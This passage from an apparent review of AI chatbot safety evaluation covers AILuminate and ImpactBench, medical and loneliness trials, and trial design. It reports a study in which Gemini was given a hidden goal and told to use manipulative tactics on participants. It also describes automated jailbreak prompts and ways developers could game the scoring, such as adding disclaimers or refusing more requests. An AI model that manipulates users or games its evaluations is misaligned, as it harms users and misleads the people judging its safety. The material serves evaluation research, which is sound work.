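The ensemble makes mistakes, mostly by flagging harmless replies. The reference score probably contains false alarms too, and they cancel out of the relative score if they make up the same share of violations in both. For example, if 30 of those 80 violations were false alarms, the true score would be 5.0%, the true reference would be 6.9%, and the relative score would still be 0.72. Correcting only the system's score would make it look like a Very Good. The errors don't cancel out for Excellent, which has an absolute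 limit. A flawless chatbot would miss that grade if the ensemble wrongly flagged just 1% of its replies. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a system's margin of error can span more than one grade.

A chatbot can also be graded Good with more violations than a buyer might expect. The reference score for indiscriminate weapons is about 24.4%, so the ensemble could flag more than a third of a chatbot's replies about these weapons and the grade would still be Good. Some of those flags would be false alarms, but a buyer who sees only the grade can't know how many.

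### Results and the assurance programme

As of September 2025, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* listed English grades for 15 systems. None was graded Excellent. Four were graded Very Good, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's small open model Gemma 2 9B. Eight were graded Good, including GPT-4o, and two Fair. OLMo, an open research model that served as a control, was graded Poor. All 15 systems date from 2024, so the grades won't help anyone choose between the chatbots of late 2026.

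The French list has only three systems. A Chinese demonstration version covers 15, but MLCommons withholds their names because the test is still in development. MLCommons also names three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified for testing but have no published grade because their providers prohibit benchmarking or asked to be left out.

A separate draft benchmark adds jailbreaks to the AILuminate prompts. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), every model did worse under these attacks, including some that do well in ordinary use. MLCommons publishes these results without naming the models.

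In February 2026, MLCommons announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers could run private benchmarks before release, first for practice and then for an official result. A risk label would summarise the result for buyers and other non-specialists, and a common framework would help people adapt the tests to other languages, regions and industries. MLCommons wants the programme to supply the measurements that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 leave out. It invites companies to start referring to the risk labels when they assess vendors, but it describes the label as an aim and gives no thresholds or launch date.

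### ImpactBench and the choice of weights

AILuminate ends each conversation after one reply, so it can't detect a chatbot that fosters dependence over time. The *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which a team led by the MIT Media Lab published in October 2026, uses conversations of up to six turns. The team turned 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks into 809 metrics, each a behaviour to look for. Of these, 460 are desirable, such as asking a student guiding questions, and 349 are undesirable, such as using pet names for the user.

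Each of the 809 metrics has three scenarios, and each scenario has a teenage and an adult version, so testing ten models takes 48,540 conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user and tries to make the model fail, for instance by bringing up a deadline in the third turn. GPT-5.6 Luna then judges whether the behaviour occurred.

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of conversations and avoided the undesirable one in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided undesirable behaviour, such as doing a student's thinking, only 16.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% on the emotional dependence benchmark. In one conversation, a simulated user complained about a sister's unhelpful advice and pressed Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash to compare itself with her. The model wrote that it lacked human empathy but called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

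These are stress tests, so the failure rates don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Experiments are needed to show whether the rates predict effects on users. Some of the scoring may also be wrong. On one benchmark about interfering with users' planning, all ten models failed every test for undesirable behaviour, and the team says it needs to check the scoring before attributing the failures to the models.

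Nineteen outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the 809 metrics. The AI judge agreed with the majority of them in 83.3% of cases (a kappa of 0.667). That figure appears to rest on only 36 conversations, because only four metrics, with nine conversations each, had the multiple reviewers per conversation needed for a majority. The experts often disagreed with each other about those four metrics. When asked whether the sample conversations properly tested the metric, the experts said yes in 20 of 33 assessments, no in three, and were unsure in ten.

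There is also a possible conflict of interest, since the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the ten models tested. It came second overall, behind GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model. This doesn't mean that Luna favoured OpenAI's models, but rescoring a sample with another company's model would be a simple way to check.

The ranking also depends on how the results are weighted. The table shows how often the five best models avoided undesirable behaviour:

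| Model | Every conversation counts equally | Every benchmark counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |

Whether Luna or Sonnet ranks higher depends on whether conversations or benchmarks are weighted equally, because the benchmarks differ so much in size. Two of them, a Stanford taxonomy of chatbot harms and the child safety benchmark KORA, supply 183 of the 349 undesirable behaviours. Neither weighting is obviously right. Those two benchmarks determine more than half of the result if conversations are weighted equally, but weighting benchmarks equally gives one with a single undesirable behaviour as much influence as KORA, which has 74.

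*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, MIT Media Lab's website for ImpactBench, presents the results as an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades. In one comparison, Luna gets a B- for an overall score of 0.71 and Sonnet a C+ for 0.69. The size of the gap depends on how the results are combined. A simple average of the rates for desirable and undesirable behaviour puts Luna 2.3 points ahead if every conversation counts equally, but both models get 65.4% if every benchmark counts equally. The ImpactBench team recommends looking at results for individual benchmarks and metrics rather than a single ranking.

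### Comparing systems

The case for shared benchmarks has three premises: that they make systems comparable, that developers can't easily tune a system to them, and that people use the results to make decisions.

Comparability is the strongest of these, but it has limits. AILuminate grades a whole system, including its filters and settings, and its rules treat a system with any of these changed as a different system. The effect on the grade can be large. Mistral Large was graded Fair in English on its own and Good with a filter on its output. A company that builds a companion chatbot on a Very Good model therefore can't claim that grade for its product. Even if it could, the grade doesn't cover users' dependence on the chatbot.

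Grades are also hard to compare over time. If small open models improved and the reference score for hate fell from 11.1% to 5%, the chatbot with a score of 8.0% would drop from Good to Fair without having changed. That makes sense if the grade is meant to compare a product with what is currently achievable, but grades can't show whether chatbots in general are getting safer.

Systems missing from the results are a bigger problem. If providers can withhold their results, those that expect a bad grade have the most reason to do so, and buyers can't tell them apart from providers with other objections. MLCommons at least names the systems that opted out, so buyers can see which ones are missing.

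### Tuning to the test

Goodhart's law affects benchmarks in two ways. Developers can learn the questions, or they can learn what the scoring rule rewards.

Keeping a benchmark's prompts hidden mainly protects against models training on them. A benchmark developer interviewed by Li and colleagues said that a prompt is valid only until its author shares it, because models will soon absorb it from their training data. He estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes. Tested companies had no advance access to AILuminate's prompts or its evaluator, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), and MLCommons holds further prompts in reserve.

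The hidden prompts aren't completely secret, though, because MLCommons has to send them to the developer's servers to test a chatbot that runs there. Ghosh and colleagues list this as one way the benchmark could fail. In *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons asks developers not to record or share the prompts. It also offers an online practice test that uses the secret evaluator, so developers can learn which responses the evaluator flags without seeing an official prompt.

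Even if the questions are hidden, developers can exploit the scoring rule, which has to be public for the grade to mean anything. AILuminate accepts medical, legal or financial advice as long as it comes with a disclaimer, and raters are told not to consider whether the advice is accurate. A developer could therefore improve its grade by adding a disclaimer to every answer. It could also make the chatbot refuse more requests, because AILuminate doesn't measure usefulness. MLCommons admits that a useless system could pass but considers this unlikely. Its rules discourage changes that raise the score without making the system safer, such as refusing to discuss whole topics, and offenders risk a permanent ban. MLCommons relies on technical checks and developers' own declarations to enforce these rules. Pairing AILuminate with a test for needless refusals, such as XSTest, which HELM Safety includes,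 would help.

A fixed set of prompts may also underestimate what a determined attacker can do. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software to refine its prompts against each model. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A good AILuminate grade is evidence of how a model responds to naive and moderately cunning users, the only kinds of users MLCommons says it tests for.

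Anyone can trace an ImpactBench score back to the metric and transcripts behind it, so outsiders can find mistakes that they could not find in AILuminate, which keeps its test material secret. But developers can also study the ImpactBench material to raise their scores. A public benchmark seems better for working out how to measure a new harm like dependence, and a hidden one for certifying products once the measure is settled.

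### Whether anyone uses the results

AILuminate's overall grade is for people making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release or buy a system. There is little evidence that benchmarks influence such decisions.

Li and colleagues found that the developers of safety benchmarks often didn't know whether anyone used their work. One had put his benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether model developers had adopted it. Another said that a bad score has no clear consequences, while a good one lets a company say its product is okay. He suspected some companies publish benchmarks for publicity.

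The interviewees in industry didn't use published benchmarks for safety decisions. Their companies relied on internal evaluations that draw on red teaming, user logs and feedback. This is reasonable because an internal test can fit the product and change as its users do. The developer of a companion chatbot would probably learn more from a month of real conversations than from any public set of prompts. But outsiders can rarely see or check these internal evaluations, so they still need shared tests.

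This is a small sample, and a benchmark can have users its makers never hear about. AILuminate also has an advantage here, because a company that wants an official grade must request it from MLCommons. Still, the *AI Index* shows a similar pattern. Almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but few report results on benchmarks for areas such as safety and fairness.

Outside organisations use shared benchmarks to judge companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, used AIR-Bench, which tests models against risks named in government regulations and company policies. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.93 out of 1, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.90, and xAI's Grok 4 0.40. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* describes how seven experts considered benchmark results alongside company policies and other documents for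 the institute's summer 2026 index. Poor results can embarrass a company, but that is different from customers refusing to buy its product. MLCommons names the backers of its assurance programme but no buyer that has rejected a product because of its grade.

Developers are less likely to maintain a benchmark that few people use. Only one of the five developers in Li and colleagues' study regularly updated his benchmark. The others had no plans to, and one said he had lost the incentive because he got no feedback. Without updates, benchmarks can miss new harms. One interviewee mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older set of health prompts would not cover.

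Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Stanford AIMS's *AIR-Bench 2024*, an entry in a database of AI tests, marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that the best models score too close to the maximum to tell apart. The Future of Life Institute's figures suggest that such a test can still help identify a company that lags far behind, but can no longer rank the leaders.

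Software packages carry notices when they become obsolete, but there is no such custom for AI benchmarks. Li and colleagues want academia and industry to agree on when to revise or retire a benchmark, for example when scores saturate, when the meaning of the harm shifts, or when real users' messages no longer resemble the test. They suggest that a body like the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could collect feedback on which benchmarks people use. AILuminate has part of such a system. Anyone who publishes a result from an outdated version must label it "obsolete", and MLCommons says it will replace prompts from time to time, though it doesn't say what would trigger a replacement.

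### Industry members as examiners

MLCommons' board includes large and small companies as well as academics. The AILuminate paper's lead author works at NVIDIA, and one of the project's three chairs works at Google. Both companies make models that qualify for the test. Sponsors could also choose to have their systems included in the first results.

MLCommons replies that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, that it defines the tests through an open process, and that several independent suppliers write the prompts. It sees little long-term incentive for anyone to cheat. Industry involvement also brings in engineers and money, and makes companies more likely to accept the results. Academic benchmarks, judging by Li and colleagues' interviews, are often left unmaintained.

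These replies are fairly convincing about cheating. Google's own Gemini 1.5 Pro got only a Good, the same as GPT-4o, while two models from Google's competitor Anthropic got a Very Good. But the replies don't address members' influence over what the test covers and how strict it is. A working group made up mainly of researchers and engineers chose the hazards by consensus, without a public comment period. Version 1.0 leaves out bias, and its grades depend on what existing small models achieve rather than on how much harm the public would accept. These choices don't require bad faith, since bias is hard to test in a single exchange and a relative scale is easier to agree on than an absolute one.

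A reasonable arrangement would let companies help to build and pay for the test, while people with no product being tested choose which hazards it covers, set the thresholds and decide whether a provider may opt out. Users and clinicians, for example, would be more likely than chatbot makers to insist on adding emotional dependence to the hazards.

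## Experiments with people who use AI systems

Shared benchmarks measure a chatbot's replies, not its users. The best way to study the users is usually a randomised trial. It assigns people to conditions by chance, so a difference between the groups probably comes from the conditions rather than from the people in them.

Many evaluations already involve people, but usually as judges. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that raters label outputs without using them for anything. Red teaming usually stops once the model produces harmful text, before anyone learns whether a user could do something with it.

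### Medical advice

In an Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues (2026, not the benchmark review described earlier), language models working alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of medical scenarios. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among the trial's 1,298 participants from the public, those who used the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A health service that relied on the first figure would expect about one user in twenty to miss the right condition, but about two in three users missed it in the trial.

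Users may leave out a symptom that the model never asks about, or may not use the right answer when the model gives it. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, attribute the drop in the Oxford trial largely to what users omitted or misdescribed, and their own experiment supports this.

Google's SymptomAI study randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user guide the conversation. The other four interviewed the user, asking either the standard questions doctors learn (when did it start, where does it hurt) or questions the chatbot chose. Two weeks later, participants reported any diagnosis they had received from a healthcare provider. For 517 of them, clinicians checked whether that diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five suggestions.

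The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-guided one. Accuracy was 77.5% with the doctors' questions and 72.1% with the chatbot's own, which isn't a significant difference. Whether the chatbot asks questions seems to matter more than which questions it asks. However, only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and the measure covers only the chatbot's list, so a user who got a correct list and then ignored it would still count as a success.

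Newer models still tend to give advice too early. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted patients, each of whom opens with a vague or misleading message. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply recommended self-care before the patient had answered any questions. One patient is vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin shot, which could mean a life-threatening emergency. None of the three models began by asking this patient about chronic illness or medication. A short instruction to ask questions first eliminated the early advice in all 9 cases, but only one model then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start. No real patients took part, and each script ran once per model and experimental condition.

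*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) offers similar evidence. It let 32 models request clinical details one at a time, and the models that obtained more details were more accurate (a correlation of 0.69), though stronger models may simply be better at both. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that laypeople valued a model's questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns.

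Information also gets lost between the model and the user. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found this in a study of 46 dermatology physicians. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw the answer and citations of an AI system called CORA and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

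The study's counts imply that CORA's own answers were right in 87.5% of the same 736 decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. They also weren't good at spotting its mistakes. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, and in 2 of 25 if they didn't. The study had no separate control group, so some of the improvement may come from a second look at the question.

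Two trials with medical students had different results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with access to a model chose the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. But in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a pilot trial, access to a model made teams neither faster nor more accurate. In 3 of 18 scenarios, every team with a model chose a wrong answer. Observers suspected that teams wrote poor prompts and trusted the model too much. Evaluators therefore can't estimate how well users will do by lowering the model's own score by a standard amount.

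### Loneliness and dependence

Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (any topic, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one). The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

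The differences between the groups were small. For equal time with the chatbot, people who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on the five-point dependence scale and 0.03 points lower on a four-point loneliness scale. People given personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but 0.06 points less dependent. An evaluator might have expected personal conversations to increase dependence.

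Time spent with the chatbot had a clearer association with harm. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and they saw less of other people. But the researchers didn't assign them to use it more, so the chatbot may not be the cause. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain this.

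The team also used language models to classify the chatbot's messages. The text version was empathetic in 47.4% of its messages, the engaging voice in 42.7% and the neutral voice in 28.5%. The text version also ignored users' boundaries least often, in 3.2% of messages compared with 14.2% for the engaging voice. But for the same amount of use, text users were the most dependent on the chatbot. An evaluation that scored only the replies would have missed this and probably rated the text version the safest. Fang and colleagues suggest that the supportive language may have encouraged reliance, though this part of their analysis was exploratory.

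### Manipulation

Google DeepMind measured a model's tactics and their effects in the same experiments. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as influence that gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example through false urgency or appeals to guilt.

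Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. Gemini also had instructions to use manipulative tactics with half of these participants and not to deceive the other half. Everyone then rated their view again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

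Akbulut and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios. In the finance studies, participants counted as having strengthened their initial view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Among those who talked to the model with manipulative instructions, 316 did and 328 did not. Among those who read the cards, 99 did and 489 did not. The odds ratio is therefore (316/328) / (99/489) = 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot and the cards had the same effect.

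| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their initial view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

*Odds ratios relative to the cards. The first number is for the model with manipulative instructions, the second for the model without them.*

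In the policy studies, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate people, and 8.8% when it wasn't. The two versions changed people's views and actions at similar rates, with no significant difference between them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views. If Akbulut and colleagues had tested only the outputs, they would have greatly overestimated the difference in how the two versions affected people.

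These results don't show that manipulation is harmless or that it never works. The odds ratios include the effects of honest persuasion, and a conversation may explain an investment better than a set of cards. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which partly explains the low ratios in that column. The counts of tactics are also uncertain because the AI judge that produced them was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but only 57.3% accurate on difficult ones.

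Results also varied by country, with India differing significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit money or take a further step on policy and health, even though fewer of them had strengthened their views. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test manipulation in the places where a system will be used and for the purposes it will serve. They name companionship among the uses still to be studied.

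### Judging AI by its effects on people

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, go further and argue that outcomes for people should be the main test of any AI system whose use has serious consequences. They collected 28 cases in which a system did well on standard measures and disappointed in practice. They see three recurring causes:

- Evaluators measure something convenient in place of what matters. Coding tools that scored well still produced security flaws in about 40% of their solutions.
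- They measure too soon. Students may do better work with AI but learn less.
- They report averages, which can hide a group for whom the system fails.

Their alternative is to measure utility, the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because they used the system:

utility = ability after use − ability before use

Evaluators would calculate utility separately for each kind of user and goal. In an invented example, a company is considering a coding assistant that passes 89% of the tests in a benchmark. The assistant's utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for junior engineers, because they lose skills, and −0.5 for security review. If the company had looked only at the benchmark, it would have adopted the assistant.

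If evaluators applied the formula to Fang and colleagues' trial as a simple before-and-after comparison, they would credit the chatbot with a fall in loneliness that it may not have caused. Mondal and Bhardwaj also allow a comparison with what people can do unaided at the same time, which is safer. Dependence is a harder problem, because a user whose goal is company every evening may be reaching it very well, so evaluators would have to add dependence as a separate outcome. The 28 cases are illustrations, so they can't show how often benchmarks mislead, and some of them, such as a hospital's sepsis alarm, don't involve generative AI.

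Mondal and Bhardwaj respond to the objection that better benchmarks would be enough. They welcome harder and fresher tests, but argue that making a test harder doesn't make fluent text correct, and that a fixed test can't follow a person over time. The manipulation experiments support them, since even a perfect count of manipulative tactics would not have predicted who changed their mind. Trials can still help improve benchmarks. For example, Hua and colleagues' vague opening messages exposed a fault that tidy medical questions miss.

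Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that monitoring products after release, which others think is enough, finds harm only once it has happened and often can't show whether the model, the user or the workplace caused it. For example, a company watching its own data would see that heavy users like those in Fang and colleagues' study were lonelier, but it wouldn't know whether the chatbot was the cause.

A third objection is that research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, already does all this. Mondal and Bhardwaj largely concede the point, but they complain that the people who build AI benchmarks haven't adopted its methods. Their concession is useful because it means that evaluators can start with existing methods.

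The most practical objection is cost. Mondal and Bhardwaj would compare the cost of a trial with the cost of the harm it prevents, such as injured patients or security breaches. That comparison is right for society, but a developer pays for the trial while other people bear much of the harm. Recruitment is easier for companies that already have users. The SymptomAI study is one example, and *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes another, in which Google used its health app to offer 5,960 adults a three-arm trial of a chatbot that prepares people for medical appointments. A university team without an app would have to find and pay its participants.

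Vaccaro and colleagues also note that a large study can take months, while models change from week to week. They suggest using older trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to effects on people, then predicting the effect of each new version from its scores. Researchers would run a new trial as a spot check or when the predicted effect crossed a danger threshold. This could save a lot of work, but only for harms where benchmark scores predict the effects on people. For example, counting a model's manipulative tactics would be a poor way to predict how much it manipulates people.

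### Whether simulated users can replace people

A cheaper option is to have a language model play the user. Akbulut and colleagues tried this in their policy studies, with simulated participants who varied in knowledge and resistance to persuasion. The table shows how many of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic.

| Gemini's instructions | Real participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
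| To manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Not told to manipulate | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The simulation put the two versions in the right order and got the ratio between them roughly right (2.9 instead of 3.4), but its rates were more than twice the real ones. Akbulut and colleagues think this is because simulated participants converse differently from real ones. The researchers could also prompt Gemini more aggressively when no real person would read the replies, which may have added to the gap.

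One comparison in one field isn't conclusive, but it suggests that simulated users and human participants suit different purposes. Simulated users can help a developer compare two versions of a chatbot, or find faults worth testing on people. They are less suited to estimating how often a fault occurs in real use, and they can't show how a chatbot affects people.

Simulated users may also be too cooperative. Hua and colleagues used one that gave short answers and revealed facts only when the model asked for them. This is more realistic than giving the model a complete case description, but a real patient may also misunderstand the question or stop reading halfway through the reply.

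Mondal and Bhardwaj consider this the strongest objection to their own proposal, which uses simulated users to keep costs down. They answer that developers must first check the simulation against data from real use, and may never approve a product based on simulation alone. Under these conditions, developers still need trials, but fewer of them.

### What short trials miss

The manipulation studies measured people's views and choices straight after the conversation, so they can't show whether any changes lasted. In Google's trial on medical appointments, people who had used the specialised chatbots were more likely to say they felt prepared, but they answered the survey immediately after the chat, before they could know whether the appointment went any better.

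Even four weeks is short for a harm like dependence. Fang and colleagues' participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the trial required, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. After the first week, their average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. The trial is reasonable evidence about moderate use of a general chatbot by ordinary adults, but much weaker evidence about a lonely person who chooses to spend three hours a night with a companion chatbot for a year.

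Skills can also fade slowly. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians answered every question themselves before they saw CORA's answer. A physician who used such a system every day might stop doing this, and a single session can't show what would happen to their judgement after a year.

Detecting rare harms depends more on the number of participants than on the length of the trial. If 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT in a given week, a random sample of 981 users would contain one or two of them on average, and nearly one such sample in four would contain none. A trial of that size can detect a small shift in the average user, but it could easily miss the few people in serious trouble.

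## A common protocol for experiments with people

Results from different chatbot trials are hard to combine. The four-week ChatGPT trial had no group without a chatbot, the manipulation studies compared Gemini with a set of cards, and the medical trials each counted success differently. With a common protocol, researchers would choose comparison groups and measures of success in the same way, or at least report them in the same format.

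The most detailed proposal is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), by a team from the AI Standards Lab and several universities. It contains 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign people to different kinds of access to AI. Many researchers call these "human uplift studies", but the team avoids the term because it assumes that AI improves something, which would be odd to assume in a trial of a companion chatbot.

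### Five principles and a template sentence

The guidelines are based on five principles. Four come from Shadish, Cook and Campbell's standard textbook on experiments, and the fifth comes from the open-science movement.

| Principle | Question | How a companion trial could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the measure capture the intended outcome? | Researchers count minutes of use and call them dependence |
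| Internal validity | Did the AI cause the difference? | The unhappiest users of one version drop out |
| External validity | To whom does the result apply? | All the participants are students |
| Statistical conclusion validity | How large is the effect, and how certain? | Researchers test twelve outcomes and report the only striking one |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can other people check the work? | The company won't name the model version |

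Doing well on one principle doesn't make up for doing badly on another.

Each guideline gives practical steps, the reason for them, and the stage of research when they apply. Under Guideline 26, for example, researchers choose one primary outcome before they start, so that they can't pick the most impressive result later. Under Guideline 24, they write down how they expect the effect to happen and what could go wrong.

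The principle of transparency has four levels:

1. Disclosure: researchers report whether and how they followed each open-science practice, such as registering their plan in advance.
2. Sharing: they put their data, code and materials where others can use them.
3. Verification: an independent party confirms that the materials are complete, that the code runs, and that the plan is older than the data.
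4. Repeatability: independent researchers rerun the analysis, try other reasonable analyses, and repeat the study with new participants.

The checks at the fourth level can give different results. The guidelines cite research in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original figure. When other teams repeated studies with new participants, the effects were typically less than half as large. The team therefore wants the strength of a claim to depend on how many of these checks a study has undergone. The second level would be hard to meet in a companion trial, because people's conversations with the chatbot are too intimate to publish. Researchers could instead give outside reviewers controlled access.

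For the finding itself, the guidelines provide a sentence with blanks to fill in. A trial of the companion chatbot might complete it like this, with invented details:

> Assignment to version 4.2 of the chatbot, with long-term memory and daily reminders, raised loss-of-control scores by an estimated 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31) over twelve weeks, compared with a version without memory or reminders. This estimate applies to British adults who live alone and have never used a companion app. More evidence is needed to extend it to other versions, populations or periods.

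A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If it is 0.8 points on a five-point questionnaire, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 0.16 points. A claim such as "AI companions make people dependent" would leave most of the blanks empty, which the team considers a typical sign that researchers are claiming too much.

The group named in the blank for the comparison also has to be one that researchers can score on the outcome. People without a chatbot can't say whether they find it hard to stop talking to one, so they can't provide a comparison score for dependence. Researchers have to either give the control group a plainer chatbot, as in the example, or choose an outcome that applies to everyone, such as loneliness.

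### Problems that come with AI

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run trials of this kind or were running one in the summer of 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Six of the studies concerned biology or biological risks, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company. The interviews are therefore better evidence about trials of what AI helps people do than about trials of emotional harm, but many of the practical problems are the same.

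People in the control group may use AI anyway. One interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, in which the control group probably can't get the drug. Anyone can download a companion app in a minute. The interviewees suggested monitoring participants, lending them restricted laptops, blocking websites, and designing payments that don't reward cheating. They also suggested an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty and researchers can exclude their data. For a companion trial, an amnesty seems more realistic than restricting participants' phones for three months.

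Excluding control participants who go looking for a companion would make the groups no longer comparable, because those participants are probably lonelier than the rest. Under the guidelines, the main analysis therefore compares all participants in the groups they were originally assigned to. Researchers then use the records of what each participant used to make a second estimate.

The model may also change during the study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model had started to refuse far more requests than when the team designed its experiment. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups may still be fair, but the result describes a changing product. If it reaches some participants before others, the groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the trial. The provider can address this by keeping a fixed version available until the study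 ends and labeling every version clearly. An outside team can't do this without the company's help, but it could send the chatbot the same test messages every day and record when the replies change.

Participants' experience with AI matters too. The interviewee from an AI company expected a complete novice to gain little from a model, but to do much better after six months of learning about AI. Researchers can measure experience beforehand and randomise novices and experienced users separately, so that each group gets a similar mix of both. Some also train participants. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that if only the AI group is trained, its members may learn about the subject as well as the tool. Training both groups may avoid this. Training would interfere with a companion trial, which aims to find out what happens when people use the product as they normally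 would.

Effects can also spread from one participant to another. An employee with access to AI might share its templates with a colleague in the control group, which would make the AI look less useful than it is. In a trial of a companion chatbot's effect on loneliness, one participant might start spending her evenings with the chatbot. If her flatmate is in the control group and becomes lonelier without her company, the difference between the groups shrinks, which could hide harm. Researchers can prevent this by assigning whole households, classes or teams to the same condition, or by recruiting people who don't know each other. Assigning households requires a larger sample, because two flatmates tend to resemble each other and provide less information than two strangers.

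Finally, people who talk to an AI know that they are doing so, and their expectations may affect the result. Researchers can at least hide the group assignments from the people who score and analyse the outcomes. The example trial's design also helps, because both groups get a chatbot and participants needn't know which features the researchers are studying.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers choose a sample size by deciding how often they are willing to be wrong. The threshold is the risk of a false alarm: at 0.05, a chatbot with no effect would still appear to have one in 5% of trials. Power is the chance of detecting an effect that is real. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is:

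people per group = 2 × (a + b)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, a depends on the threshold (1.96 for 0.05 and 2.81 for 0.005), and b depends on the power (0.84 for 80% and 1.64 for 95%). The table uses d = 0.2 and unrounded values of a and b.

| Threshold and power | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 80% | 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² | 393 |
| 0.005 and 80% | 2 × (2.81 + 0.84)² / 0.2² | 666 |
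| 0.005 and 80%, when a fifth of controls use AI anyway | 2 × (2.81 + 0.84)² / 0.16² | about 1,040 |
| 0.05 and 95% | 2 × (1.96 + 1.64)² / 0.2² | 650 |

Most fields use a significance threshold of 0.05. The guidelines propose 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because the field is young and an early false alarm could set a bad precedent. The stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants.

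The required sample grows further if people in the control group use a companion app on their own. If a fifth of them do and get its full effect, the control group's average rises by 0.04 standard deviations and the difference between the groups falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Because the formula squares the effect, the required sample increases by 56%. After the trial, researchers can divide 0.16 by 0.8 to estimate the undiluted effect, but this doesn't make the estimate more certain.

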